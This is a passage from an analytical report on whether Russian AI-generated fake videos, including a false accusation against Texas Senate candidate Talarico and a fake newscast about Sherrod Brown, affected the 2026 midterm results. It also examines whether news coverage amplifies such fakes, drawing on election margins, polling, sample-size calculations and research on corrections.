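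Kaplan's idea looks easier to test than Linvill's because officials count turnout. In Texas, turnout was 51.5% of registered voters, about 14 percentage points lower than the last time this seat was on the ballot. That drop does not prove that voters lost heart, because the earlier election was in 2020, a presidential year, when turnout is always much higher. A fair test would compare Texans who saw the fake with similar Texans who did not, and only a minority of the state can have seen it.

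Linvill's view is better supported for ordinary partisan posts, mainly because it fits the studies of persuasion in general elections. Kaplan may still be right about some staged accusations, since disgust at a supposed abuser is a stronger reaction than most political posts produce. Both could also be right about the same video, if it reinforced a dislike that got a few more people to vote.

### What the results in Texas and Ohio can show

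Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by 55.1% to 43.0%, a margin of 1,196,376 votes. On election night, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reported that he was the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate seat since 1988. Sherrod Brown, whom the fake Cleveland newscast had falsely accused of sexual assault, won in Ohio by 50.2% to 44.9%, a margin of 250,273 votes.

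Both men targeted by the fakes won, in states that Trump had carried comfortably two years earlier. To reverse the results, the fakes would have had to switch almost 600,000 more votes in Texas and about 125,000 more in Ohio. The video probably appeared on too few Texans' screens to decide that race.

Nobody knows what the margins would have been without the fakes, so it's not possible to conclude from them that the fakes had no effect. Talarico won by more than a million votes, but the false accusation could have lost him 20,000 votes or gained him 20,000 from people who were disgusted by the smear.

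The polls were too inaccurate to show a loss or gain of 20,000 votes, which is only 0.2% of the 9.9 million Texans who voted. They had given Talarico a narrow lead, and he won by 12 points. His doing better than the polls predicted fits poorly with the idea that the smear was devastating, but polls can be wrong for many reasons.

A comparison with other Democrats on the same ballot is somewhat better, because they faced the same electorate on the same day. The Democratic candidates for attorney general and lieutenant governor won with 52.4% and 51.7%. Talarico's share was about three points higher, and a badly damaged candidate would not be expected to outperform them. But he also faced a weaker opponent than they did. The Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023, though the Senate acquitted him, and his legal troubles were an issue in the Republican primary. Talarico might have run four points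 ahead of the other two without the fake.

Comparing ballots cast before the videos with later ones would not work either. The videos appeared on the second day of early voting, so few ballots had been cast before then, and first-day voters tend to be committed partisans.

Much larger factors also affected these races. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the Ohio vote that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted," and he also pointed to the economy (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Democrats won nearly every statewide office in Ohio and every one on the ballot in Texas, including races in which no known Russian video had attacked a candidate.

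The Russian fake wasn't the only AI-made attack on Talarico. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published an advertisement in which an AI-generated likeness of Talarico read aloud posts he had written. In June the state's governor, Greg Abbott, shared an apparently AI-edited picture of Talarico as a woman, according to PolitiFact. The race was also the most expensive in Senate history. A voter who thought worse of Talarico by November could have been influenced by the Russian fake, by these other attacks or by the rest of the campaign.

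To separate out the Russian video, researchers would need two groups of voters who differed only in whether they had seen it. Even then, small effects require very large groups. By a standard formula, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who would vote for the candidate anyway, and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 and 0.84 set the usual limits on false alarms and missed effects. With p at 0.5 and a difference of one percentage point, n is about 39,000. For a difference of a tenth of a point, n is 3.9 million, which may well be more than the number of Texans who saw the video. Researchers need fewer people if they interview the same voters before and after, but nobody knew in September which fake would need studying.

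### Whether publicity helps the operators

The fakes seem to have reached a modest number of voters, so news coverage may account for some of their audience. Sullum (2022) made a related complaint before the previous midterms in *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He criticised The New York Times for raising alarm about Russian trolls despite a lack of evidence that their work had a meaningful impact. In his view, Russian propaganda had succeeded mainly in persuading credulous Americans that it was a grave threat to democracy.

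Sullum had a point about the 2022 campaign. Graphika itself had reported that the campaign's midterm phase had so far achieved "minimal traction". An American who learns about such an operation from a front page may well overestimate it, and a voter who thinks foreigners are swinging elections has a reason to distrust the result. Even if nobody believed the trolls' cartoons, that distrust would serve one of the aims researchers attribute to Moscow.

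A more direct risk is that coverage will teach people a false accusation they had never heard. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, three experiments with a total of 1,718 participants. A week after reading corrections of false claims that were new to them, people on the whole did not believe the claims more than those who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

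This finding is reassuring about clear written corrections, the usual form of a fact-check. It applies less well to a television segment that plays ten seconds of a fake confession with a caption underneath. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that people may still be influenced by such a clip even if they accept the caption. Together, the two studies support describing a fake rather than showing it.

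Some of the 2026 coverage took care not to spread the material further. NPR's written report explains how Storm-1516 works but never names Talarico or describes the accusation, referring only to "a baseless accusation" against a Democratic Senate candidate. In 2022, Graphika similarly published only a limited sample of the cartoons.

However, a Texan who had already seen the video and searched for Talarico's name would not have found NPR's report very useful, because it left out the name. That person needed the Lead Stories article, which identified the video, quoted the real former student and explained what was wrong with the video. The accusation was already circulating widely on X by the time the article came out on 21 October, so staying silent would mostly have left the fake unchallenged.

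The effect of covering the celebrity clips is harder to judge. Bloomberg and the outlets that repeated its story almost certainly described the clips to more real people than had seen them on X. But Bloomberg's main finding was that the audience was fake, which makes the operation look less powerful and gives readers a reason to ignore high view counts on strange videos in future. An article that reported "hundreds of thousands of views" without saying the audience was fake would have helped the operators.
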